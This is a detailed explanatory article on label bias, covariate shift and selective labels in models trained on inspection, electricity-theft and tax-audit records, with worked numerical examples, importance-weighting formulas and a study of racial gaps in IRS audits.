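# Label bias and covariate shift in models trained on audit, inspection and other administrative records

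## How labelled records come to differ from the population a model scores

Many tax offices, hospitals, banks and courts now train statistical models on records of their past cases to help decide what to do with new ones. A tax office might use past audit results to predict which of this year's returns understate income, and a hospital might use past test results to predict which patients need a test. But auditors chose the returns they audited because they looked odd, and doctors ordered the tests because the patients looked ill. Returns that nobody audited have no result on file. Sometimes the recorded quantity also differs from the one the model is supposed to predict, such as when a file contains a patient's bills instead of a measure of their illness.

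Label bias and covariate shift are two ways in which the records used to train a model can differ from the population it will score. With either, a model can look accurate in testing but be wrong about a large share of the cases it scores in use.

### Supervised learning and the i.i.d. assumption

The models in question come from supervised learning. A developer starts with past cases, each with some recorded inputs X (a shop's district, a borrower's income) and a known outcome, or label, Y (in breach or not, repaid or not). An algorithm then searches a family of functions for one, h, whose predictions h(X) come close to Y. A loss function ℓ(h(X), Y) puts a number on "close", for instance 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The developer wants a small expected error, which is the average loss over all the cases the model will score:

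R(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)]

Nobody can calculate this average, because the outcomes of those cases are still unknown. The algorithm therefore minimises the average loss over the n past cases with known outcomes.

This substitution assumes that training and deployment cases are independent draws from the same distribution (the "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d., assumption). If so, the expected loss on each past case is R(h), and the expected average loss is also R(h). The empirical error is then an unbiased estimator of the expected error (Kimura and Hino, 2024, *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*). This holds only for a function fixed in advance, since a function chosen for its fit to certain cases will look better on those cases than on others. Developers therefore train on part of the records and measure the error on the rest.

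Held-out testing detects a model that has memorised its training cases. It does not detect differences between the records and the population, because the developer splits one set of records in two and both halves share those differences. The test gives a good estimate of how the model would perform on more records of the same kind.

Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, gives every case a selection indicator S in addition to X and Y. S equals 1 if somebody inspected, tested or approved the case, so that its outcome is on record, and 0 otherwise. The cases with S = 1 form the labelled sample, and all the cases that the model will score form the deployment population. A held-out test estimates the expected loss on labelled cases, E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1], but the developer wants the expected loss over the whole deployment population, E[ℓ(h(X),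 Y)].

### Two districts with the same breach rate

Suppose a city has two districts, A and B, each with 1,000 shops, and that 100 shops in each district break the hygiene rules, a true breach rate of 10%. Inspectors visit 400 shops in A and 100 in B, and the only input on file is the district. The breach rates that appear in the file depend on how the inspectors chose the shops in B and on what a clerk enters for the shops they never visited.

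| Choice of visits and treatment of the rest | Breaches on file, A | Breaches on file, B | Apparent rate, A | Apparent rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By lot; unvisited shops left out | 40 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| By lot; unvisited shops entered as clean | 40 | 10 | 4% | 1% |
| By lot in A, on tips in B; unvisited shops left out | 40 | 40 | 10% | 40% |

If inspectors choose shops at random within each district and the unvisited shops are left out of the data, the breach rates are right but the counts are misleading. A map of recorded breaches shows four times as many in A as in the other district, but a model that estimates the chance of a breach in each district gets 10% for both. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs differs between the labelled sample and the deployment population, while P(Y|X), the outcome rate at each input, stays the same. Here, 80% of the visited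 shops are in A, compared with 50% of all shops in the city.

Covariate shift distorts a plain average of the model's errors unless the model does equally well everywhere. If a model is right about 95% of shops in A and 75% in B, its accuracy is 91% on held-out visits and 85% across the city. Whether the shift also damages the model itself is less clear. Zadrozny separates learning methods whose output, given enough data, depends only on P(Y|X) from methods whose output also depends on how common each kind of input is. She puts logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve to the probability of the outcome, in the first group, and naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as unrelated to one another once the label is known, in the second. To test this, she took a public census dataset, made people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set as older people, and tested the models on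 everyone. With logistic regression, the extra error from training on the skewed sample shrank as the sample grew. With naive Bayes, the error increased as the skewed sample grew. By her analysis, decision trees should also have suffered, but they did very well, which she could explain only tentatively.

Logistic regression copes well with covariate shift only when its curve has the right shape. Amos Storkey explains why in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. He argues that a smoking ban changes how many people smoke but not the cancer risk of a person with given habits, so a correct model of that risk needs no adjustment. A straight line fitted to a curved relation may need it, because the line fits most closely where the training points are dense. Storkey regards correction for covariate shift more as a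 way to save computation, by using a simple model that works in the region that matters, than as a remedy for the shift. Kimura and Hino cite later work in which flexible models also needed correction when they could not express the true relation. Models of tax evasion or disease built on whatever an agency happened to record probably have the wrong shape fairly often, so it is risky to assume that they need no correction.

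In label shift, the share of positive cases, P(Y), changes while the inputs typical of each class, P(X|Y), stay the same. For example, junk mail becomes more common but looks the same as before. Analysts sometimes create label shift deliberately by discarding most of the repaid loans from a dataset so that the few defaults carry more weight in training. They can correct for this because they know how much they discarded. A change in P(Y|X) is more serious. If the city tightens its hygiene rules, some kitchens that complied last year are in breach this year. Their old labels are now wrong, and reweighting the records doesn't correct them.

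### When the label is wrong

For the second row of the table, the clerk gave all 2,000 shops a label by entering "clean" wherever the file showed no breach. District A now appears four times as bad as District B, and this time the rates are misleading as well as the counts. The clerk has introduced label bias, a systematic difference between the recorded label and the outcome the model is meant to predict. A recorded quantity that stands in for that outcome is called a proxy label.

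The usual measures of performance don't reveal the error. One of the most common is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose a model ranks every shop in A above every shop in B. Its AUC is 0.65 on the clerk's labels but 0.5 on the true breaches, because breaches are equally common in both districts. Testing the model on a held-out portion of the clerk's file would give 0.65 again, apart from chance variation.

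Improving a model's prediction of a proxy can even worsen its prediction of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove this for adding one more input to a model, in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. In the simplest version of their result, the model's prediction is linear in the extra input. If, with the other inputs held fixed, the extra input correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the opposite direction or not at all, then leaving it out lowers the mean squared error on the true outcome.

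District is an input of this sort in the clerk's file. Without it, a model trained on the file predicts a 2.5% chance of a breach for every shop. With it, the model predicts 4% in A and 1% in B, which fits the file better. But the average squared gap between the predictions and the true rate of 10% rises from 56.25 to 58.5 squared percentage points.

The paper's main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending itself, adding it to the model improves the forecast of arrests but worsens the forecast of crime. This problem does not arise when the proxy differs from the outcome only by independent noise, so the usual advice that more information helps generally holds in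 that case.

### When the choice of cases depends on the outcome

The third row involves no false labels. Inspectors in B visited 100 shops that had received complaints and found 40 in breach. Of the 900 shops they didn't visit, 60 were also in breach, a rate of 6.7%. A model trained on the visits will predict a rate of 40% for B, and a test on a held-out half of the visits will support that prediction. But 40% is four times the district's true rate of 10%, and six times the rate among the unvisited shops, from which the city wants to choose its next inspections.

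Weighting by district cannot correct this, because it multiplies all 100 visits in B by the same number, so the breach rate among them stays at 40%. Within B, a shop in breach had a 40% chance of a visit, while a clean shop had a 6.7% chance (60 out of 900). Whether a shop was visited (S) therefore depends on whether it was in breach (Y), even among shops with identical inputs.

When visits were chosen by lot within each district, selection was on recorded information, because S depended only on inputs the model has. S and Y were therefore independent given X. Tips introduce selection on unrecorded information, because S then also depends on things that the model does not see and that are related to the outcome. The literature has no settled terms for these two kinds of selection. Zadrozny uses "sample selection bias" mainly for selection that depends only on the recorded inputs, whereas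 Storkey reserves the term for selection that depends on the outcome and calls all other selection covariate shift.

Zadrozny advises including in X every variable that affected selection, even those with no direct bearing on the outcome. For the shops, that means recording the tips. This would deal with the hidden dependence but expose another gap. If inspectors in B visit only shops they have received tips about, the other shops there have no chance of a visit, and the file contains nothing about them. This violates positivity, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of being in the labelled sample. A model can still score untipped shops, but only by extrapolation. Inspecting some of them at random would provide the missing data.

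Outcomes that are visible only for cases an earlier decision selected are called selective labels. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, and describes meeting the problem as a graduate student consulting for a small-loans company. When a lending model would have refused a loan that the loan officers had made, D'Amour could check the file to see whether the borrower repaid, but when the model would have made a loan that the officers had refused, there was no repayment record to check. The officers may also have acted on impressions they never wrote down, as the inspectors did with the tips.

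Positivity tends to fail in such settings because the people who select cases are themselves trying to predict the outcome, and the cases they find easiest to rule out never enter the records (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*). In New Hampshire, for instance, someone arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no record of how such defendants behave when released. A model trained on selected cases estimates P(Y|X, S = 1), the outcome rate among cases that a human chose to select, but its users treat this estimate as P(Y|X).

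De-Arteaga and colleagues also showed that a standard test can miss the damage. They used the first referral of each of 47,305 children to the child-maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. Whether a child was later placed outside the home is known only for investigated reports. To create a case with a known answer, the researchers kept the real decisions and outcomes only for reports with a predicted chance of investigation above 0.9, and marked all the others as not investigated and not followed by a placement. A model trained on the investigated reports then performed very poorly in part of its range, but this showed up only when the test set also included the reports screened out with confidence. The altered data are an extreme case. In the real data the difference in overall performance was negligible, apparently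 because call workers screened out few reports with such confidence.

### Deployment error as a weighted average

Under certain conditions the labelled sample does contain enough to work out a model's error in deployment. Write p_dep(x) for the frequency of inputs x in the deployment population and p(x | S = 1) for their frequency in the labelled sample. Then

R_dep(h) = E[w(X) · ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1], with w(x) = p_dep(x) / p(x | S = 1)

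In words, the deployment error is the average loss over the labelled cases, with each case counted in proportion to how much commoner its kind is in the deployment population than in the labelled sample. This is importance weighting. To see why it works, write the right-hand side as a sum over all x and y of

w(x) · ℓ(h(x), y) · p(x | S = 1) · p(y | x, S = 1)

The weight replaces p(x | S = 1) with p_dep(x). The weighted error then equals the deployment error, provided that p(y | x, S = 1), the outcome rate among labelled cases with inputs x, matches the outcome rate in deployment at the same x.

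The weight has two parts when the records come from one population and the model will serve another, such as a second city. With p_src(x) for the frequency of x in the population behind the records, and selection probabilities that refer to that population, Bayes' rule gives

w(x) = [p_dep(x) / p_src(x)] × [P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x)]

The left-hand factor carries the estimate from the old population to the new one, and the right-hand factor undoes the selection. Zadrozny proved the version with selection only, and tried it on records of donations to a charity. She kept donors in the upper half of the income scale with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.3. Over 1,000 repetitions the plain average of the kept donations came out consistently too high, while the weighted average centred on the true figure of 15.62, at the cost of slightly more scatter. Ulichney and Coston (2026),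 in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, give the identity with both factors and state what it requires:

- In the population behind the records, selection depends only on recorded information.
- P(Y|X) is the same there as in the deployment population.
- Positivity holds, with P(S = 1 | x) bounded away from zero.
- The two populations overlap, so that no kind of case in deployment is absent, or vanishingly rare, in the population behind the records.

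The notation also depends on the assumption that the recorded Y is the Y of interest. Under label bias, the recorded Y is only a proxy, so the weighted average estimates the model's error at predicting that proxy.

An analyst can partly check positivity and overlap because the inputs of unlabelled cases are usually on file, so a kind of shop that inspectors never visit shows up as a kind with no labels. The other two listed conditions have no such check, and Ulichney and Coston note that neither is directly testable from the observable data. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 shops in a district are in breach and inspectors visit 100 at random. They would expect to find 40 breaches, which would make their file look exactly like the one from B, where the true number is 100 and the visits followed tips. Without some assumption about the 900 unvisited shops, the file from B is compatible with any breach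 rate from 4% (all of them clean) to 94% (all of them in breach). D'Amour describes formal bounds on a model's performance that rest on the same reasoning, counting the undecided cases first as all bad and then as all good.

Label bias is just as hard to detect from the records alone. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls it fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data, since a difference between two groups in the records may come from biased labels or from a real difference. Determining which usually takes people who know how the labels were produced, or a new study designed for the purpose.

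Even where the conditions hold, the weights can make the estimate unstable. If P(S = 1 | x) is tiny for some kind of case, a few labelled examples represent a large part of the population, and the estimate depends heavily on each one. Kimura and Hino describe a common compromise of raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which adds some bias but makes the estimate more stable. Ulichney and Coston instead combine the weights with a model of the loss.

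### Where the ideas came from

Economists, medical statisticians and machine-learning researchers each found this problem in their own data. The economist James Heckman studied wages, which are recorded only for people with jobs. If having children affects whether a woman takes a job but not the wage employers offer her, a regression on working women alone can still show a link between children and pay. In *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (1979), Heckman treated the bias as an omitted-variable problem and proposed a two-stage correction. The analyst estimates each person's chance of being in the sample, then adds a term calculated from that chance to the wage regression. The method can correct for selection on unrecorded information, which weighting cannot, but its standard form assumes that the unrecorded influences on selection and on wages follow a joint normal distribution.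 As Zadrozny points out, it also applies only to linear regression, so it was of limited use for classifiers.

In medicine this problem is called verification bias, a name from a 1983 paper by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes. Doctors mostly use a biopsy to check a scan result when the scan looks abnormal. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example with 500 patients. The scan is abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan is abnormal in 91% of those with cancer (50 of 55) and normal in 58% of those without it (35 of 60).

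Begg and Greenes's correction applies the cancer rates among biopsied patients to unbiopsied patients with the same scan result. This gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the scan detects only 57% of cancers and clears 91% of healthy patients, nearly the reverse of the uncorrected figures. The correction assumes that the scan result alone decided who had a biopsy. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that when doctors also use other information about the patient, even the estimated cancer rate for a given scan result is wrong. The corrected detection rate also depends heavily on the five cancers found after normal scans, because each counts as ten in the corrected total. If the biopsies had found three instead, the rate would have been 69%.

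In 2000, the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira formally defined covariate shift and proposed weighting each training case by the ratio of its frequency in deployment to its frequency in training. Because these weights can be unstable in small samples, he also proposed a compromise that makes them more equal.

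## Electricity theft: inspections concentrated in some neighbourhoods

Electricity companies lose part of the power they distribute to theft, faulty meters and billing errors. Engineers call these non-technical losses, as distinct from the energy lost as heat in cables and transformers. Glauner, Meira and colleagues (2016), in *The Challenge of Non-Technical Loss Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, cite reports of losses of up to 40% of all electricity distributed in countries such as Brazil, India, Malaysia and Lebanon. Customers steal electricity by tampering with the meter so that it records less, running a line around it, or bribing the meter reader. A technician who visits the property can often detect the theft, but visits are expensive, so companies train models to choose which addresses to inspect.

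The training data usually come from past inspections. The inputs are what the company knew before each visit, such as two years of monthly meter readings, the tariff and the address, and the label is what the technician found. The model then scores current customers, technicians visit those with the highest scores, and their findings go into the training data for the next model.

Coma-Puig and Carmona (2020), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach based on Explainability to Improve NTL Detection*, describe a system they built for a Spanish utility to detect non-technical losses (NTL), which include theft. In one region with more than a million customers, they had about 10,500 labelled cases of loss and almost 300,000 without. Repeat offenders are over-represented in the company's records, and customers from regions where it saw no business reason to run an inspection campaign are under-represented.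 Weather can also affect where inspections take place. Glauner and colleagues give the example of a small inland town that receives most of the inspections because its consumption changes more over the year than a large coastal city's, and these changes trigger visits. They knew of no earlier work on theft detection that dealt with this kind of bias. Previous studies had implicitly treated the inspected customers as a random sample of all customers.

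### Telling inspected customers from the rest

A year later, Glauner, Migliosi and colleagues measured the mismatch at an electricity provider in one Brazilian state (*Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?*, 2017). The provider had 3.6 million customers and 820,000 inspection results. Technicians had visited about 620,000 customers at least once and had never visited the other 3 million or so.

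If technicians had chosen customers by lot, nothing in the records would separate the visited customers from the others, and a classifier trained to tell them apart would do no better than chance. The test works like this:

1. Label every inspected customer S = 1 and every other customer S = 0, and set the inspection results aside.
2. Divide the customers into ten parts. Train a decision tree on nine of them to predict S from the recorded inputs, and test it on the tenth. Repeat until each part has served as the test.
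3. Score each test with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) and average the ten scores.
4. Do this for 100 different settings of the tree and keep the highest average.

The score is calculated from four counts. TP is the number of inspected customers the tree classifies correctly, and FN is the number it classifies incorrectly. TN and FP are the corresponding counts for uninspected customers.

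MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect classifier, about 0 for guessing, and −1 for a classifier that is always wrong. Accuracy would be misleading here because technicians had never visited 83% of the Brazilian customers. A classifier that always answered "uninspected" would be right 83% of the time, but the numerator of its MCC would be zero.

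Suppose we compare 1,000 inspected customers, 80% of them urban, with 1,000 customers from a population that is half urban and half rural. The best rule labels every urban customer "inspected". This gives TP = 800, FN = 200, FP = 500 and TN = 500, and an MCC of 0.31.

In the Brazilian data, location separated the two groups best:

| Inputs given to the tree | MCC |
|---|---|
| Location | 0.224 |
| Customer class (residential, commercial, rural and so on) | 0.163 |
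| Number of wires | 0.141 |
| Meter type | 0.132 |
| Voltage | 0.071 |
| Contract status | 0.037 |
| All six together | 0.273 |

Glauner and colleagues compare these values with a threshold of 0.2, which they took from a company's blog post, and only location exceeds it on its own. The threshold has no fixed meaning, because the MCC also depends on the relative size of the two groups, although *Impact of Biases in Big Data* (Glauner, Valtchev and State, 2018) calls the measure insensitive to class imbalance. In the urban-rural example, the same difference between the groups gives 0.23 instead of 0.31 if there are 4,800 population customers for every 1,000 inspected ones, which is roughly the Brazilian ratio. The Brazilian figure for location is therefore about what one would get if 80% of inspected customers and 50% of the others lived in towns.

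The true clustering is probably stronger, because each tree sorted cases into fewer than 20 sets, too few to separate the state's 19,026 neighbourhoods. When Glauner and colleagues ran the test separately within regions, municipalities, localities and neighbourhoods, the highest scores tended to rise as the areas got smaller. Some neighbourhoods had too few customers, or too few of one group, to test.

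A high MCC shows that the inputs of inspected and uninspected customers differ. Whether this harms a theft detector depends on the detector and on whether those inputs are related to theft. The 2017 study concludes that models trained on these inspections will be unreliable, but did not measure the error of any theft model.

### The same score with a different theft rate

The classifier never uses the inspection results, so it cannot detect a change in P(Y|X). Suppose 100 of 1,000 rural households with identical records steal electricity. If technicians visit 50 households at random, they will find about five thieves. If they follow tips, they might find 30, which raises the recorded theft rate from 10% to 60%. The classifier's score is the same in both cases, because its data contain 50 visited and 950 unvisited households either way.

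A company could inspect 5% of every kind of household in every neighbourhood, choosing them all from tips, and still get an MCC near zero. This kind of test has the same limit when developers use it to monitor a deployed model.

Wrong labels don't affect the score either. Glauner and colleagues noticed in earlier work that some customers recorded as honest were probably stealing electricity. They suggest that these customers may have bribed or threatened the technician, or hidden the theft too well. If bribery is common in one district, the recorded theft rate there will be too low, however many homes technicians visit.

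### Weighting an urban sample to match the population

Importance weighting (see the opening section for the general formula) can correct for the uneven mix of customers when selection depends only on recorded information. In the earlier example, the labelled sample is 80% urban and 20% rural, but the population is split evenly. Suppose a theft detector is wrong about 5% of urban customers and 20% of rural ones.

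Error in the sample: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

Error in deployment: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%

A held-out test on the inspected customers would give a figure of about 8%. To correct this figure, the developer weights each case by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the sample. Urban cases get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and rural cases a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5.

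Weighted error: 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20% = 2.5% + 10% = 12.5%

The correction costs precision, because half of the estimate now depends on a fifth of the cases. A common measure of this cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For 1,000 inspected customers, the weights add up to 800 × 0.625 + 200 × 2.5 = 1,000, and their squares add up to 800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5² = 1,562.5. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640, or 64% of the number inspected. This formula assumes that errors vary equally in both groups, but they vary more among rural customers, so the real loss of precision is somewhat greater.

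The cost rises steeply as rural inspections become rarer:

| Rural customers among 1,000 inspected | Unweighted error | Rural weight | Effective sample size | Effect of one more rural error on the weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8% | 2.5 | 640 | 0.25 points |
| 50 | 5.75% | 10 | 190 | 1 point |
| 10 | 5.15% | 50 | 40 | 5 points |

The unweighted error falls from row to row, although the model, the population and the true error of 12.5% stay the same. With ten rural customers, the developer should expect two rural errors, which would make the weighted estimate correct. But there is about a one in nine chance of seeing none, and the weighted estimate would then be about 2.5%, below the urban error rate.

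If there were no rural inspections, positivity would fail and the rural weight would be 0.5 divided by zero. A developer who used only the urban cases would report 5%. Glauner and colleagues proposed using a spatial statistical model to estimate a non-zero chance of inspection for every location. The developer could then calculate the weight, but would still not know how the detector performs in places that technicians have never visited.

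### When the model itself needs weights

Developers can also apply the weights during training, but this helps only some models. Suppose 5% of urban customers and 15% of rural customers steal electricity. A model that has to predict the same rate for everyone learns 7% from the 80/20 sample, while weighted training would give it the population rate of 10%. A model that can predict a separate rate for each group learns 5% and 15% from either the sample's mix or the population's, apart from chance variation. The weights don't change this model's predictions because they multiply every case within a group by the same number.

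The second model is correctly specified, meaning it can express the true relation between inputs and outcome, so it needs only enough cases of each kind. Estimating its average error still requires weighting.

Glauner and colleagues call Zadrozny's two groups of learning methods "local" and "global". Local learners, which depend only on P(Y|X), include logistic regression and the hard-margin support vector machine. The latter finds the boundary that puts every training case on the correct side with the widest possible gap around it. Only the cases nearest the boundary determine its position, so adding a thousand urban customers far from it would not move it.

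Global learners are also affected by how common each kind of input is. A soft-margin support vector machine allows some mistakes and adds up the penalties for them across all the cases, so it may accept more mistakes on rural customers to avoid mistakes on urban ones. Decision trees are global too, because they choose each split by how much it improves the fit across all the cases that reach it. A tree with few splits will tend to use them on the most common kind of customer. With more splits and more data, it can fit the other kinds as well, which may be why trees did better in Zadrozny's experiment than her analysis predicted.

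These categories are only a rough guide for theft detection. The hard-margin machine, for instance, needs a boundary that separates thieves from honest customers without error, which real inspection data are unlikely to allow. And a model flexible enough to represent any pattern of rural theft still won't learn it reliably from ten rural customers, whether or not those customers are weighted.

### Corrections tried on inspection records

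In *On the Reduction of Biases in Big Data Sets*, Glauner, State and colleagues (2018) tried weighted training on 150,700 Brazilian customers with two years of readings before their latest inspection. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, and added the weights one type at a time. The average AUC rose from 0.595 without weights to 0.644 with weights for the share of thieves, 0.714 after adding location, and 0.740 after adding customer class.

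This is a large gain, but it is difficult to interpret. All the test customers had been inspected, and weights that move a model towards the whole population would not normally help it rank inspected customers. They might if the researchers also weighted the test, but they do not say whether they did. They also combined the separate weights by taking their harmonic mean, an average that is pulled towards small values. If a customer has a weight of 2.5 for location and 2 for class, and location and class are unrelated, the correct combined weight is the product, 5. The harmonic mean is 2.2. Using it limits extreme weights but leaves much of the shift uncorrected. Glauner and colleagues planned to build an unbiased test set next.

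In Spain, Coma-Puig and Carmona gave more weight to under-represented customers, with inconclusive results. Some changes that had done well on held-out records did badly in real campaigns. They then had company experts examine which inputs drove the model's scores. In one demonstration, a single case of 260,000 kWh of recovered energy, about 74 years of typical household use, had distorted the model. After they cut its label to roughly a quarter and removed two inputs, the 200 top-ranked test customers accounted for about 257,000 kWh of recoverable energy, up from 249,000. The test customers again came from past visits, and the researchers warn against fully trusting such a test.

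### Field results from 2025 and 2026

*A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Electricity Fraud Detection* (Monteiro, Castor and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.999 on a test set from a Peruvian utility. It also notes that the customers a utility counts as honest inevitably include undetected fraudsters. In a test on such labels, flagging one of these fraudsters counts as a false alarm and missing one counts as a correct answer.

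Haramaini, Fitri and colleagues (2026) tested their model in the field in a much larger study, *A Hybrid Stacking Ensemble Model with Multidimensional Features for Electricity Theft Detection*. They scored 2.36 million customers of PLN, Indonesia's state electricity company, in West Java. Technicians inspected the 12,407 with the highest scores and confirmed theft in 8,933 cases, or 72.0%. Under PLN's old rules, comparable campaigns had confirmed theft in 15.3% of cases.

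This is an impressive result for a company that wants productive visits. But it is little evidence about theft among the other 99.5% of customers, since a model could reach 72% in the places inspectors already knew and miss most theft elsewhere. The 72% may overstate new discoveries too. The model scored every customer, including the 70% whose records it had trained on, so some of the confirmed thieves may already have been labelled as thieves in the training data. The paper also describes 12,407 field inspections as the source of its training labels, so it is unclear how separate the two sets of inspections were.

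The labels may also be unreliable. Haramaini and colleagues count 29,387 thieves in their test set, far more than 12,407 inspections could have found. At their stated ratio of 22.8 honest customers to each thief, the test set must have held about 700,000 customers, close to 30% of the total, so nearly every customer had a label. PLN can hardly have inspected them all, so customers with no recorded theft were probably counted as honest, like the unvisited shops in the clerk's file.

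Sensors on the network can help detect theft with less reliance on past inspections. E.DSO's *AI-Powered Fraud Detection in LV Networks* (2025) describes a system at the Spanish distributor UFD that compares the electricity flowing into a local line with the readings of the meters on that line. Software then estimates, for each meter, the ratio of energy consumed to energy registered. A ratio of 4 means the customer pays for one unit in four. The system monitors more than 3 million meters and generates tens of inspections a week, with 95% accuracy by the company's own figures.

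That percentage, like the one from West Java, describes only the customers the system selected. The sensors cover lines serving 75% of UFD's customers, so the method can't yet reach the rest. It would also be hard to copy in many of the countries with the greatest losses. Glauner and colleagues explain that the layout of the network there changes constantly and that companies would have to read all the meters on a line at the same time. Smart meters have also ended many of the routine visits during which UFD's staff used to notice tampering. Those visits had a statistical advantage over targeted inspections because they also took technicians to customers nobody suspected.

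## United States tax audits: what random audits reveal about targeted ones

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the United States federal tax agency, audits some people it has no reason to suspect. Its National Research Program sorts tax returns into groups, or strata, and selects returns at random from each. Auditors then check the selected returns almost line by line. Between 2010 and 2014, they checked about 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year this way.

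Audits that are not random are called operational audits, and the IRS chooses them by simple rules, human review or risk scores. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports 780,627 operational audits for tax year 2014. Random audits made up about 2% of all audits for that year.

The random audits meet the conditions for importance weighting by design, because the IRS knows each return's chance of selection and that chance depends only on recorded information.

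Operational audits are much harder to generalise from. They cover only selected returns and usually check only part of each one. An auditor who checks whether a child qualifies for a tax credit may never look at the taxpayer's business income, so a return can pass the audit and still be wrong.

The recorded result can also be wrong about the item the auditor did check. About 70% of audits take place by mail, and if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time, the IRS generally disallows the claim. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of mail audits of one credit in which up to 75% ended in a finding against the taxpayer because of a missing reply, undeliverable mail or an insufficient response. Some of these people may have qualified for the credit. Elzayn and colleagues add that failure to respond is more common among Black taxpayers. Because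 of this label bias, a model trained on these results would partly learn to predict which taxpayers don't respond.

The Discriminant Index Function, a risk score for individual returns that the IRS introduced in 1969, avoids much of this trouble because it depends on the random audits. The IRS used it to select about 29% of the field audits that its small-business division closed in fiscal 2023, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a review by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Random selection doesn't guarantee correct labels, however, because even a line-by-line audit can miss income. Black and colleagues note that the random audits understate evasion by people with high incomes.

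### Measuring a racial gap without data on race

Elzayn and colleagues used both kinds of audit to study how often the IRS audits Black taxpayers. They had about 148 million returns for 2014, that year's operational audits, and 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014. None of these records gives the taxpayer's race.

Bayes' rule combines a taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood into an estimated probability, b, that the taxpayer is Black, on the assumption that the three are unrelated to one another among people of the same race. The average of b was 12.2%, which matches the census figure for the Black share of the population.

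The two obvious ways to turn these probabilities into a gap in audit rates err in opposite directions in this setting. Suppose there are 2,000 taxpayers, half with b = 0.8 and half with b = 0.2, with the following true audit rates.

| Group | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, others | Audit rate, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 taxpayers with b = 0.8 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 taxpayers with b = 0.2 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

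The overall rates are 3.24% for Black taxpayers and 1.06% for others, a gap of 2.18 percentage points. A researcher without data on taxpayers' race can see only the last column.

The probabilistic estimator counts a fraction b of each taxpayer as Black. The estimated audit rate is therefore 0.8 × 2.9% + 0.2 × 1.4% = 2.6% for Black taxpayers and 0.2 × 2.9% + 0.8 × 1.4% = 1.7% for others. The gap of 0.9 percentage points is too small, because the method attributes some audits of Black taxpayers to their non-Black neighbours and vice versa.

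The linear estimator fits a straight line to audit rates against b and takes its slope, which here is (2.9% − 1.4%) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 2.5 points. This is too large because people in the first group, whatever their race, are audited at a rate 0.3 points higher than people of the same race in the second, and the method attributes that difference to race.

With S = 1 for an audited return, B = 1 for a Black taxpayer and D for the true gap, the general results are:

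Probabilistic estimate = D − E[Cov(S, B | b)] / Var(B)

Linear estimate = D + E[Cov(S, b | B)] / Var(b)

If both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The first is positive if Black taxpayers face more audits than others with the same b. The second is positive if audits rise with b among people of the same race. To check the signs, Treasury staff matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both covariances were positive for taxpayers as a whole.

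The resulting gap in audit rates is between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, compared with an overall audit rate of about 0.5%. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Results were similar for other years between 2010 and 2018, and when race was estimated from neighbourhood alone.

### Where the gap arises

Most of the gap comes from people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a refundable credit for working people on low and middle incomes. Claimants who owe no tax receive it as a payment. In 2014 it was worth up to $496 for a claimant without children and up to $6,143 for one with three or more. To count for the credit, a child must be related to the claimant in one of several specified ways and live with them for more than half the year.

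The IRS audits EITC claimants more often than other people, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. Among claimants, Black taxpayers were also 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as others. In the researchers' main breakdown, the higher claim rate accounts for about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates, and the difference among claimants accounts for 70% to 73%. Other reasonable breakdowns put the latter share anywhere from 32% to 83%.

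A system called the Dependent Database automatically selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns. Race is not among its inputs, so no official could have singled out those taxpayers by race.

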